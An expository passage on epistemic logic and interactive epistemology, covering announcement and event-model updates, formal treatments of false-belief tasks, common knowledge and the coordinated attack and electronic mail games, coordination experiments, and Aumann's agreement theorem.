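Suppose it is raining and Bob, in an office without windows, doesn't know. Ann tells him, "It is raining and you do not know it." If *r* stands for "it is raining," her sentence is *r ∧ ¬K<sub>b</sub>r*. It is true when she says it, since Bob has a link to a dry world. The announcement deletes the dry world, so Bob now knows that it is raining, and the second half of Ann's sentence is now false. Logicians call a sentence like Ann's a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

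Announcing something true doesn't always make it common knowledge. It does for plain facts, such as which side of a coin is up, because announcements don't change those. In other cases, it becomes common knowledge that the sentence was true just before the announcement.

Plaza gives a less obvious example, which can also be told about the coin. Ann has looked at it. If the coin is tails up, a friend may have told Bob, but Ann doesn't know whether the friend did. If it is heads up, the friend has said nothing. All of this is common knowledge. The coin is in fact heads up, and Ann says, "I know that you don't know which side is up." She could only be sure of that if the coin were heads up, so Bob works out that it is, and her statement is no longer true.

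The muddy children puzzle also depends on this effect. When nobody steps forward at the first request, it is as if the children had all announced that none of them knew whether they were muddy. This was true, and because of it Amy and Ben now know that they are.

### Events that only some people notice

Deleting worlds doesn't work for private events. If Ann looks at the coin while Bob's back is turned, the tails world has to stay, because Bob still considers it possible. He also thinks that Ann hasn't looked, and the new model has to include this false belief.

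In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki found a general method for updating the model, which treats uncertainty about what is happening in the same way as uncertainty about the facts. An event model contains the events that might be taking place. For each person, it links an event to the events that, for all that person can tell, are happening instead. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen. For example, Ann can see heads only if the coin is heads up. Later versions add postconditions, the facts that an event brings about.

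The product update combines the two models:

1. Pair each old world with each event whose precondition is true there. These pairs are the new worlds, and the actual world together with the actual event is the new actual world.
2. Copy the facts from the old world, and change them if the event has a postcondition.
3. Link the pair (*w*, *e*) to the pair (*v*, *f*) for a person if that person has a link from *w* to *v* in the old model and a link from *e* to *f* in the event model.

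The event model for a public announcement has a single event, whose precondition is the announced statement, and each agent's only link leads from this event to itself. Pairing the old worlds with this event leaves exactly the worlds where the statement is true, which is Plaza's rule.

The coin model in the previous section is also the result of an update. At first neither Ann nor Bob has seen the coin, so there are two worlds and both people have links between them. Then Ann looks while Bob watches. She sees either heads or tails, and only she can tell these two events apart. Only two pairs of world and event satisfy the preconditions, heads with "sees heads" and tails with "sees tails". Bob has a link between these pairs because he has one between the old worlds and one between the events. Ann has no link between them, so she knows which side is up, and Bob knows that she knows.

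If Ann looks in secret, the two events are that she sees heads and that nothing happens. From the first event, Ann's only link leads back to the same event, but Bob's leads to the second. This time there are three pairs, so the model grows from two worlds to three. The second event can happen in either old world, but the first can happen only in the one where the coin is heads up. In the actual world, Ann knows that the coin is heads up, and Bob believes that neither of them knows which side is up.

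The method also covers cases where people are wrong about what someone else has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a three-event model in which someone secretly learns that a statement is true while everybody else thinks she has secretly learned that it is false.

### Sally and Anne, step by step

In *Seeing is Believing*, the logician Thomas Bolander uses the product update to work through the Sally–Anne story. His first version tracks three facts: whether the marble is in the basket, whether it is in the box, and whether Sally is in the room. The links stand for belief. The model starts with one world, in which Sally is in the room and holds the marble, and both girls have a link from this world to itself.

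1. Sally puts the marble in the basket. Both girls see this, so there is only one event, and its postcondition is that the marble is in the basket. The model still has one world.
2. Sally leaves. This is again one event that both girls notice. It changes one fact, that Sally is in the room.
3. Anne moves the marble. Now there are two events, the move and nothing. Anne's link from the move leads back to the move. Sally's leads to the event in which nothing happens, and from there both girls' links lead back to the same event. The one old world combines with the two events to give two new worlds. In the actual one the marble is in the box, and in the other it is in the basket. Sally's only link from the actual world leads to the basket world.
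4. Sally comes back, and both girls notice. In both worlds she is now in the room.

Sally believes whatever is true in the basket world, so she believes that the marble is in the basket. The links also determine second-order beliefs. Anne's link from the actual world leads back to it, so Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. In the basket world, both girls' links lead back to that same world, so Sally believes that Anne also believes the marble is in the basket.

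The answer is right, but only because the modeller chose an event model that fits Sally's absence. Suppose Sally stays in the room and watches Anne take the marble out of the basket. With the same event model, she still ends up believing that the marble is in the basket, a flaw that Bolander himself points out. The story mentions only that Anne moves the marble. The modeller had to work out that Sally would miss this and draw her link accordingly, and that inference is most of what the false-belief task is supposed to test.

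### Who sees whom

Bolander solves this by making "Sally sees Anne" one of the facts in the model and attaching conditions to the links between events. Sally's link from the move leads back to the move if she sees Anne, and to the event in which nothing happens if she doesn't. The update checks the condition separately in each world. When Sally leaves, "Sally sees Anne" and "Anne sees Sally" both become false, and when she returns both become true again. The same event model for the move therefore gives the right answer whether or not Sally is in the room.

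Two kinds of event are then enough for the whole story: somebody makes something true, or somebody starts or stops seeing somebody. The same two kinds also work for second-order tasks. In one such task, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. He then peeks through the window, without Mary noticing, and sees her move the chocolate to a box. The child has to say where Mary thinks John believes the chocolate is.

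Before Mary moves the chocolate, the model has two worlds, and in both of them the chocolate is in the drawer. In the actual world John sees Mary. Her only link leads to the other world, in which he doesn't see her. When she moves the chocolate, three worlds matter:

- In the actual world, the chocolate is in the box and John has seen the move. His link leads back to this world, so he believes that the chocolate is in the box.
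- Mary's link leads to a world where the chocolate is in the box but John wasn't watching.
- From that world, John's link leads to a third one, where the chocolate is still in the drawer.

So Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is in the drawer. The model also represents third-order beliefs. John's link from the actual world leads back to that same world, so he believes that Mary believes that he believes the chocolate is in the drawer.

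Bolander proves that, starting from the same situation, no event model with two events and ordinary links can produce this result. The smallest ordinary model that can do so has three events, and its links already have the pattern of the answer, so the modeller would have to solve the task before formalising it. Ordinary models also grow quickly with the number of people. To describe an action that each of *n* people may or may not see, they need 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> + 1 events, which is 513 for ten people, while a model with conditions on its links needs only two.

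Whoever translates the story still has to understand that someone peeking through a window can see into the room, and that people inside may not notice. They also have to decide who notices when one person starts or stops watching another. For example, Bolander mentions that someone in the same room as their spouse will see everything he does, but may not see when he stops paying attention. Bolander leaves out motives because the task itself ignores them, but a real person in Sally's place might know that Anne wants the marble and might well suspect her of taking it.

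### Learning something one had ruled out

Neither the Sally–Anne story nor the chocolate story includes an announcement. Bolander left announcements out of his formalism, partly because they can make people's beliefs contradictory. Suppose that when Sally comes back, Anne tells her that the marble is in the box. This is true, so the rule for public announcements deletes the basket world. Sally's only link led to that world, so she now has no links. People believe whatever is true in every world their links lead to, and when there are no such worlds, every statement meets this condition. Sally therefore believes every statement, including both that the marble is in the box and that it isn't.

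The update has destroyed the property that matches axiom D, the principle that people don't contradict themselves. Models of knowledge avoid this problem as long as every announcement is true, because everyone has a link from the actual world to itself and a true announcement never deletes the actual world. But a mistake can delete it. Suppose that only Amy is muddy, so the actual world is *mcc*, but she fails to step forward at the first request. The update then deletes *mcc*. Ben can see no mud except Amy's, so he concludes that she must have seen some on him. Cath reasons the same way about herself, and at the second request both of them step forward, certain but wrong.

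A better model keeps the worlds that a person considers unlikely. In a plausibility model, each person ranks all the worlds compatible with their information. They believe what is true in the most plausible of these worlds, and they know, in a very strong sense, what is true in all of them. The ranking may contain ties, but it must compare any two compatible worlds, and it can't contain an endless sequence of ever more plausible worlds. These conditions ensure that there is always a set of most plausible worlds to define belief.

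When Sally returns, she ranks the basket world above the box world. Anne's announcement deletes the basket world, leaving the box world at the top, so Sally changes her mind without contradicting herself. One can also ask, without changing the model, what she would believe if she learned something. Logicians write *B<sub>a</sub><sup>φ</sup>ψ* for "*a* believes *ψ* given *φ*", which is true if *ψ* is true in the most plausible *φ*-worlds compatible with *a*'s information.

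A softer update handles statements that people don't completely trust. It ranks all the worlds where the statement is true above those where it is false, keeps the order within each group, and deletes nothing. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of update in a program that tracks what a conversation has established. The program deletes worlds when an engineer reports seeing an error, but only reorders them when she suggests a possible cause, so that the group can drop the suggestion later.

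Plausibility models are the easiest way to model lies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert tells someone that a claim is true, although he knows it is false. She trusts him, so she ranks the worlds where the claim is true as most plausible, but she doesn't rule out the others. In the model she has a false belief, he knows that she has it, and she can correct it if she finds out more. Several of the psychologists' false-belief tasks include untrue statements, and Bolander expects to need plausibility models for those.

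The ranking can also represent a belief that would survive learning any further truth, which is stronger than ordinary belief but weaker than the very strong kind of knowledge. Suppose Anne moved the marble to the box and later put it back in the basket. Sally correctly believes that it is in the basket. But if she learned only that Anne had moved it to the box, she would wrongly conclude that it was still there. Like the driver who happened to look at the only real barn, she is right by luck, so she arguably doesn't know where the marble is.

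Moore sentences cause difficulties here as well. The classic theory of belief revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, requires that people who accept a piece of information believe it afterwards. If Bob accepts that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it is, he can't go on believing both, since he now believes that it is raining. Separating his beliefs about the moment before the announcement from his beliefs about the present solves the problem. After Ann's announcement, Bob can consistently believe that it was raining and that he didn't believe it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to looking at an old photograph of oneself.

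Plausibility models resolve the contradiction, but the modeller has to supply the plausibility ranking, and the logic only determines what follows from it. For example, the Sally–Anne story does not specify whether Sally, on finding the basket empty, would first suspect Anne or a hole in the basket.

### What the updates cost to compute

A computer can carry out any of these updates, but it may take a long time. Two problems are involved. One is to check whether a statement is true in a given model, and the other is to decide whether any model at all could make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the main results, which date from 2004 to 2013:

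| What the language contains | Checking a given model | Deciding whether any model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcements, one person | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Public announcements, several people | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Public announcements and common knowledge | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Event models | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and computer scientists usually count such problems as tractable. For NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. For the two hardest classes in the table, exponential time is unavoidable.

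Even the polynomial entries can mean long running times, because the model itself can be huge. Thirty children have 2<sup>30</sup> possible combinations of muddy and clean foreheads, which is more than a billion worlds. According to calculations by He and colleagues, a program that lists all the worlds needs time proportional to their number for a deletion, and slightly longer for a reordering because it has to sort them. The proof by induction avoids this work because it only counts muddy children. That works because the children are interchangeable, unlike the people in most real groups.

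With event models, the number of worlds can also grow at each step. If a story starts with *w* worlds and has *u* events, each with at most *e* alternatives, it ends with at most *w* × *e<sup>u</sup>* worlds. Twenty private events with two alternatives each can turn a single world into about a million. Most stories stay far below this limit. The Sally and Anne story, for example, ends with two worlds.

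In *Reasoning about Reasoning about Reasoning*, Verbrugge (2023) considers these results alongside the tractable cognition thesis, according to which people can only solve computationally tractable problems. If the thesis is right and computing updates is intractable, people either reason about each other's minds in some other way or face situations that are easier than the worst case. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) formalised theory of mind as the problem of working out, from a starting model and a series of event models, whether somebody ends up with a certain belief, and studied which restrictions would make this problem easier. They proved that it is PSPACE-complete and that limiting the order of the beliefs does not by itself make it tractable.

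Once the final model is available, each extra level of nesting in a question only means following one more set of links. The formula for the number of worlds suggests that limiting the number of events in a story, and the alternatives for each event, is better than limiting the depth of nesting. The final model then stays small, and a computer can answer even a tenth-order question about it with little computation. People struggle with high-order questions even in very short stories, so their difficulty probably has less to do with the number of worlds than with keeping track of whose belief is inside whose.

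## Checking whether a fact is common knowledge

In a Kripke model, one checks for common knowledge by following chains of links between worlds. In real life nobody has a list of the worlds, so one has to look at how people learned the fact. Suppose a manager emails a new deadline to ten people. If the addresses are visible, everyone can see who else received the message. If she hides them, all ten know the deadline, but none of them knows that the others do.

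Halpern and Moses describe two ways for a group to reach common knowledge, which they take from a 1981 paper by Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. Licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means because they belong to a community whose members all had to learn it. The muddy children have common knowledge of their father's statement because they were together when he made it. An engineer can imitate the drivers' case by installing the same facts in every machine on a network. Imitating the children's case is harder because machines only exchange messages and are never together in the way the children were.

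### Three accounts of common knowledge

The definition used so far is an endless list of levels of "everyone knows". Clark objected that knowing the whole list would take an infinitely large mind. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, replies that people already know infinitely many things. Anyone who knows that there are no unicorns also knows that there aren't exactly two of them, or exactly three, and so on. These facts all follow from one short piece of knowledge, so the list wouldn't require an infinite mind if it also followed from something short.

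The fixed-point account supplies a short formula:

*Cφ ↔ E(φ ∧ Cφ)*

A fact *φ* is common knowledge if and only if everyone knows both *φ* and that *φ* is common knowledge. Since common knowledge appears on both sides of this condition, we can treat it as an equation, *X ↔ E(φ ∧ X)*, where *E* means "everyone knows" and *X* is the unknown. The equation has several solutions. A contradiction is one, since it is false and nobody can know it, which makes both sides false. Common knowledge of *φ* is the weakest solution, the one that all the others imply, and logicians call it the greatest fixed point.

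On this account, one can prove that *φ* is common knowledge by finding a true statement *S* such that, whenever *S* is true, everyone knows both *S* and *φ*. This requires checking only one level of knowledge instead of infinitely many. For the muddy children, *S* could be "the father has told us all that somebody is muddy."

David Lewis started from the situation that people share. Suppose Ann and Bob are sitting at a table with the coin lying heads up between them, this time without a cup. On Lewis's account, this situation makes it common knowledge that the coin is heads up if three conditions hold:

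- Both have reason to believe that they are in this situation.
- The situation indicates to both of them that both have reason to believe this.
- The situation indicates to both of them that the coin is heads up.

A situation "indicates" something to Ann if having reason to believe she is in it also gives her reason to believe that thing. So Ann has reason to believe that the coin is heads up. She also has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe they are sitting there. If she assumes that he draws the same conclusions from this as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe the coin is heads up. Bob can reason the same way about her, she can work out that he can, and this reasoning can continue without end.

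Lewis's conditions give people reasons for beliefs that they may not actually form. Ann may never think about the fifth level, so she may lack common knowledge in the sense of the endless list. Jon Barwise compared the three accounts in 1988. He thought the fixed point was the right analysis of common knowledge and that the shared situation explained how people usually come to have it.

In practice, Lewis's second condition is the one to check because it is the easiest to miss. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of people in an apartment building who look through cracks in their drapes and see an act of vandalism in the courtyard. What happened is obvious to each of them, but they see nothing to indicate that their neighbours are watching.

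### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they will win, but if only one attacks it will be defeated. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. On this night he gets through every time.

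General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn," and B receives it. A doesn't know that B received it, so he won't attack yet. B sends the messenger back with a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrives. If it doesn't, A won't attack, so B needs a confirmation of his confirmation. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the general who sent the latest message doesn't know whether it arrived.

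No plan can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose one did, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. This number can't be zero, because B would then never have heard of the attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if the message is lost. The generals would therefore also attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

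Halpern and Moses explain this result in terms of common knowledge. They first show that under any plan that guarantees a joint attack, the generals have common knowledge of the attack when it happens. A general's actions depend only on what he has observed, so if A attacks, he also attacks in every other history in which he has observed the same things. The plan guarantees that B attacks in those histories too, so A knows that both are attacking. By the same reasoning, B knows it too. Since both generals know of the attack whenever it happens, it is common knowledge by the proof rule for fixed points.

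They then prove that when messages may get lost, a fact can be common knowledge only if it would also have been common knowledge at that time had no message arrived. The proof removes messages one at a time, starting with the last one to arrive. The general who sent that message can't tell whether it arrived. If a fact is common knowledge in one of two histories that he can't tell apart, it is common knowledge in the other too, because otherwise he wouldn't know that it was common knowledge. Repeating this step leads to a history in which no message arrives and the generals don't attack. The attack is therefore never common knowledge, and under a plan that rules out attacking alone, nobody ever attacks.

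The theorem allows for facts that become common knowledge without messages. If both generals can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

Reliable delivery is not enough for common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain. Suppose one machine, R2, sends a message to another, D2, and it is common knowledge that messages arrive either at once or after exactly one second. R2 has to wait one second to be sure that D2 has the message. D2 can't tell whether the message was sent just then or a second earlier, so it has to wait one second after receiving it to know that R2 is sure. R2 therefore has to wait two seconds after sending the message to know that D2 knows this. Every further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so the machines never reach common knowledge that D2 has the message. If every message took exactly one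 second, they would reach it after one second. The same is true if they share a clock and R2 writes the time on the message.

Children don't all take in a sentence at the same instant either. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, even people cannot gain common knowledge of a new fact. They still consider the concept useful, because a model that ignores such delays is often accurate enough, and few actions have to be exactly simultaneous. If all the machines on a network receive a broadcast within one second of each other, they can reach a weaker state that is enough for actions that may be up to a second apart. This state is also defined as a fixed point.

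### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players can fail to coordinate after any number of messages, even if they are willing to accept a small risk, as real generals might be. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B, and the best choice depends on the state of the world. They should both choose A in state 1, which has probability 0.51, and both choose B in state 2.

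Suppose each player gets 2 if both make the right choice. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4. In all other cases a player gets 0, so choosing A never leads to a loss.

Only Lizzi learns the state. In state 2, her computer sends a message to Joanna's. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability *e*, here 0.1. At the end, each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

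1. Lizzi has sent nothing. The state is 1, and we assume that she chooses A, which can't do worse than B there.
2. Joanna has sent nothing. Either the state is 1 (probability 0.51), or it is 2 and Lizzi's message got lost (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). This makes state 1 about 91% likely, and in state 1 Lizzi chooses A. Joanna can expect 1.82 from A and at most −3.47 from B, so she chooses A.
3. Lizzi has sent one message and heard nothing back. She knows that the state is 2. Either her message got lost, with probability *e*, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that her own message got lost is therefore *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*), which is 0.526. In that case Joanna has sent nothing and chooses A. B gives Lizzi at most −4 × 0.526 + 2 × 0.474 = −1.16, while A gives her 0, so she chooses A.
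4. Joanna has sent one message and heard nothing more. The calculation is the same as in step 3, with Lizzi's choice from that step in place of Joanna's, so Joanna chooses A.

The same calculation applies to every later message. However many messages have arrived, each player thinks it more likely than not that her own last message got lost, in which case the other player is still at the previous step and chooses A. A better network doesn't help, because 1/(2 − *e*) is always more than one half. If only one message in a thousand gets lost, the computers send a thousand messages on average, and Lizzi and Joanna still both choose A and earn nothing. If state 2 were common knowledge, they could both choose B and earn 2 each.

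The only requirement on the payoffs is that a player who chooses B alone must lose at least as much as she would gain if both players chose it. *Faulty Communication* shows that, under this condition, the result also holds with more realistic message timing and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition than common knowledge in 1989. Someone *p*-believes a statement if they give it a probability of at least *p*. A statement is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on. All the levels remain, but each requires high probability instead of certainty. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, summarises their result as showing that common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1 supports roughly the same equilibrium behaviour as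 common knowledge.

After many messages in the electronic mail game, Lizzi and Joanna have many levels of knowledge about the state, but at each step a player assigns a probability of only 0.474 to her last message having arrived. For any *p* above 0.474, a chain of doubts leads back to the case in which Joanna has heard nothing, so state 2 never becomes common *p*-belief.

Two messages can achieve more than a thousand, depending on how they are sent. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players symmetrically. Suppose he sends nothing in state 1 and one message to each player in state 2, and each message is independently lost with probability 0.05. If Lizzi gets her message, she is 95% sure that Joanna got one too, and vice versa. If both messages arrive, state 2 is common 0.95-belief, although neither player knows that the other knows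 the state is 2.

They can now agree to choose B if they get a message and A if they don't. If Lizzi gets a message, she expects 2 × 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 1.7 from B and 0 from A. With these payoffs, B is the better choice whenever she is more than two-thirds sure that Joanna will choose it too. In about one case in ten, one of them will choose B alone and lose 4. It is also still an equilibrium for both to choose A whether or not they get a message, so common *p*-belief makes coordination possible but doesn't guarantee it.

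To check a real case this way, one estimates how likely it is that somebody missed the event and weighs that against how bad it would be to act alone. One also asks whether the people who noticed can be confident that the others did too. Musicians standing in a circle can be, since each can see and hear all the others.

### How people coordinate

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from shared knowledge, another name for mutual knowledge and its finite levels. Participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, which was worth the risk only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher did so only when the price was high enough. The participants learned the day's price in one of four ways:

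- A messenger told them, and they had no sign that the butcher knew.
- The messenger said that he had told the butcher too, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew.
- The messenger had also told the butcher that the baker would hear the price, but not that the baker would hear about this conversation.
- A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10% of those with private knowledge made buns, as did just under half of those with either kind of shared knowledge. More people made buns after hearing the loudspeaker than after any message from the messenger. Thomas and his colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category. But somebody reasoning like Lizzi would not have taken the risk without common knowledge, as almost half of those with shared knowledge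 did.

The instructions in this experiment spelled out who knew what. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) investigated whether people notice the difference when they have to work out who knows what for themselves. In their example, Agnes and Bertram are climbing a mountain by different routes and have divided their overnight equipment between their backpacks. Both see bad weather coming. It is best if both go back to base, but if only one does, the other will be stranded at the top. The climbers can text each other over an unreliable network, so they are in much the same position as Lizzi and Joanna.

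Bolander and his colleagues built a two-player game with this structure and ran three experiments with 802 participants. The relevant fact could never become common knowledge, only shared knowledge of some finite depth. Even at shallow depths, the players acted, and were about as certain of their choices, as if they had common knowledge, and they incurred heavy penalties when coordination failed. They may have been unable to tell shared knowledge from common knowledge, or assumed that their partners couldn't. Their choices are more reasonable if the second explanation is right, since going back to base is a good choice if one's partner is sure to do the same. But in follow-up questions and interviews, players said they had common knowledge and that coordination was guaranteed.

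People might coordinate on a public signal without thinking about other minds, as corals presumably do when they release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people directly about nested beliefs. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about events such as a car crash that Edward and his neighbour Sally either watched together or learned about separately. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts. When the event was public, the average rating was 88 out of 100 for a thought about the crash itself and 73 for a thought with six levels of nesting. Participants also saw a sentence with eighteen levels, which nobody could follow, and said whether such a belief was justified. In the public condition 63% said it was, compared with 23% when only Sally knew that both of them knew about the crash. In a second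 study, 57 people watched animated videos, and 89.5% said the belief was justified for a public event, compared with 17.5% for an event that each character had seen privately.

People therefore infer deeply nested beliefs from public events, though some also infer them where they aren't justified. Two of the three researchers made this mistake when designing the second study, assuming that a situation supported two levels of nested belief when it didn't. The third spotted the error.

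### Whether anyone has common knowledge

Lederman thinks people may never have common knowledge, even of things in plain view. In his main example, Roman and Columba are perfect reasoners on a game show. They see a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then another with a 300 cm mast. If the second mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the second mast isn't taller, pays $100.

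Lederman's argument implies that Roman and Columba don't have common knowledge that the second mast is taller than 100 cm, even though this seems completely open between them. The same object can look slightly different to different people, and Lederman assumes a difference of 3%, in line with experiments on perception. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it looked 291 cm tall to her, then for all she knew it would look about 282 cm tall to him. After 37 such steps the height is 97 cm. So the statement that the mast is taller than 100 cm is false with 38 levels of "both know" in front of it, and common knowledge requires it to be true at every level.

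The argument resembles Williamson's about the unmarked clock, but it relies only on what people don't know about each other's minds. Roman may know exactly how the mast looks to him and everything about his own knowledge, so defending axiom 4 doesn't block the argument. Lederman extends it to announcements by varying how a sentence sounds, until the listeners lack common knowledge that it wasn't an animal noise. He concedes that the argument needs demanding premises, such as that both players have learned publicly how much perception varies. He takes the argument as a reason to explore the idea that nobody ever has common knowledge, not as a proof.

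If Lederman is right, something else must explain why Roman and Columba would press their buttons, and he proposes experience. Roman only needs to know that Columba will press, and he has often seen people do their part when it is obvious what would be best for everyone. Pedestrians avoid each other, for example, and diners don't drop the soup they are passing. If Roman needs to think about Columba's knowledge at all, four levels would be plenty.

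This also fits the experiments. A loudspeaker may persuade people because public announcements have worked before, and half the bakers were content with one or two levels of shared knowledge. The ratings De Freitas and colleagues collected show that people attribute deeply nested beliefs to others, but not that anyone has such beliefs.

Daniel Greco, who defends axiom 4, replies that the social sciences explain a good deal of behaviour with models that use common knowledge, and that this counts against any theory of knowledge that rules out common knowledge. Lederman answers that the evidence for these models is poor and that they are popular partly because they are elegant.

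Another reply rejects the premise about perception. Critics argue that a person to whom something looks a certain way can sometimes know that it doesn't look slightly different to someone else. The argument relies on the premise all the way from 300 cm down to 100 cm, so widespread exceptions would block it.

One could also claim only common *p*-belief. Suppose Roman and Columba know that the show owns only two boats, with masts of 100 cm and 300 cm. If the mast looks 270 cm tall to Roman, he will be almost sure that it is really 300 cm tall and that it looks close to 300 cm to Columba as well. The heights then no longer get lower with each step from one person's view to the other's. But this assumes that both are certain about the two boats, certain that the other is certain, and so on. Lederman makes the same objection to the theorems that support common *p*-belief, which assume common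 certainty about things like the payoffs and the players' rationality. He knows of no compelling argument for common *p*-belief that starts from common *p*-belief alone.

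## Adding probabilities and choices

In the electronic mail game, Lizzi had to consider how likely it was that her message had arrived and how much she would lose by choosing B alone. A Kripke model contains neither number. Interactive epistemology, the study of what players know and believe about each other, adds both. Probabilities represent how likely people think each world is, and payoffs make it possible to work out what they would choose given those beliefs.

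### Information partitions

Game theorists usually write the underlying model in Aumann's notation, with a set Ω of states, which are the possible worlds. Each person *i* has an information partition *Π<sub>i</sub>*, which puts each state in exactly one cell. A person learns only which cell the actual state is in. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which a coin is heads up. Person *i* knows the event *E* at state *ω* if and only if *Π<sub>i</sub>(ω) ⊆ E*, where *Π<sub>i</sub>(ω)* is the cell that contains *ω*. This means that *E* happens in every state in that cell.

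This partition model is an S5 model in different notation. If we link two states whenever they are in the same cell of a person's partition, we get that person's links in the Kripke model. If we then group each state with all the states it links to, we get the partition back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if someone's knowledge of events satisfies the S5 axioms, the sets of states they consider possible form a partition.

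For common knowledge, chains of overlapping cells replace chains of links. We start with Ann's cell at the actual state, add every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, then every cell of Ann's that overlaps those, and continue until there are no new states to add. The resulting set, *M*, is a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Bob's cells. An event is common knowledge if and only if it happens in every state in *M*.

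A prior *p* gives each state a probability before anyone has learned anything. Once a person learns that the actual state is in cell *C*, their posterior probability for an event *A* is *p(A ∩ C)/p(C)*. If the coin under the cup is fair, Bob's posterior for heads is 1/2, and Ann's is 1 or 0 because she has looked.

An agent can have a posterior of 1 for an event without knowing that it occurred. Bob's cell might include a state in which the coin is balanced on its edge, and he might give that state probability 0. He would then be certain that the coin isn't on its edge, even though his information doesn't rule it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), game theorists usually mean probability 1 when they write "belief".

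### The agreement theorem

Aumann's theorem, that two people with the same prior have equal posteriors for an event *A* if these posteriors are common knowledge, has a short proof:

1. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is *q* and Bob's is *r*. Then Ann's posterior is *q* and Bob's is *r* in every state in *M*.
2. In each of Ann's cells *C* within *M*, *p(A ∩ C) = q × p(C)*, by the definition of a posterior.
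3. These cells make up the whole of *M*, so adding up the equations gives *p(A ∩ M) = q × p(M)*.
4. The same argument with Bob's cells gives *p(A ∩ M) = r × p(M)*.
5. Since *p(M)* is not zero, *q = r*.

Ann and Bob may have completely different evidence, and neither needs to know the other's. But knowing each other's posteriors doesn't guarantee that they agree, as Aumann showed with four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Ann's cells are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, and Bob's are {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*d*}. The event is {*a*, *d*}. In the actual state, *a*, Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. However, Bob can't rule out *c*. In that state Ann couldn't rule out *d*, where Bob would be certain of the event. So Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior, and the two can go on disagreeing.

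### Reaching agreement by talking

When John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis came across Aumann's paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it at first. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis then proved that two people with a common prior and finite partitions will reach agreement if they take turns announcing their posteriors.

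Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the actual state is 1, so the event hasn't happened. Each announcement is public and deletes the states in which the speaker would have announced something else.

| Announcement | States the speaker considers possible | States deleted | States left |
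|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 (she would have announced 0) | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 (he would have announced 0) | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 (she would have announced 1) | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 | None | 1 to 3 |

Ann announces 1/3 twice, but Bob learns something different each time. At first she would also have announced 1/3 in states 4, 5 and 6. Bob's announcement then rules out 5 and 6, so if the state were 4, she would now know it and be certain of the event. By repeating 1/3 she reveals that the state isn't 4. The muddy children learn in the same way from seeing each other stand still.

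The exchange must end because any announcement that would give the listener new information in at least one state splits one of the listener's cells, and a finite number of cells can split only finitely often. Once no announcement could split a cell, each person's posterior is constant across each of the other's cells. It is therefore constant along every chain of overlapping cells, which makes it common knowledge, so the posteriors are equal by Aumann's theorem.

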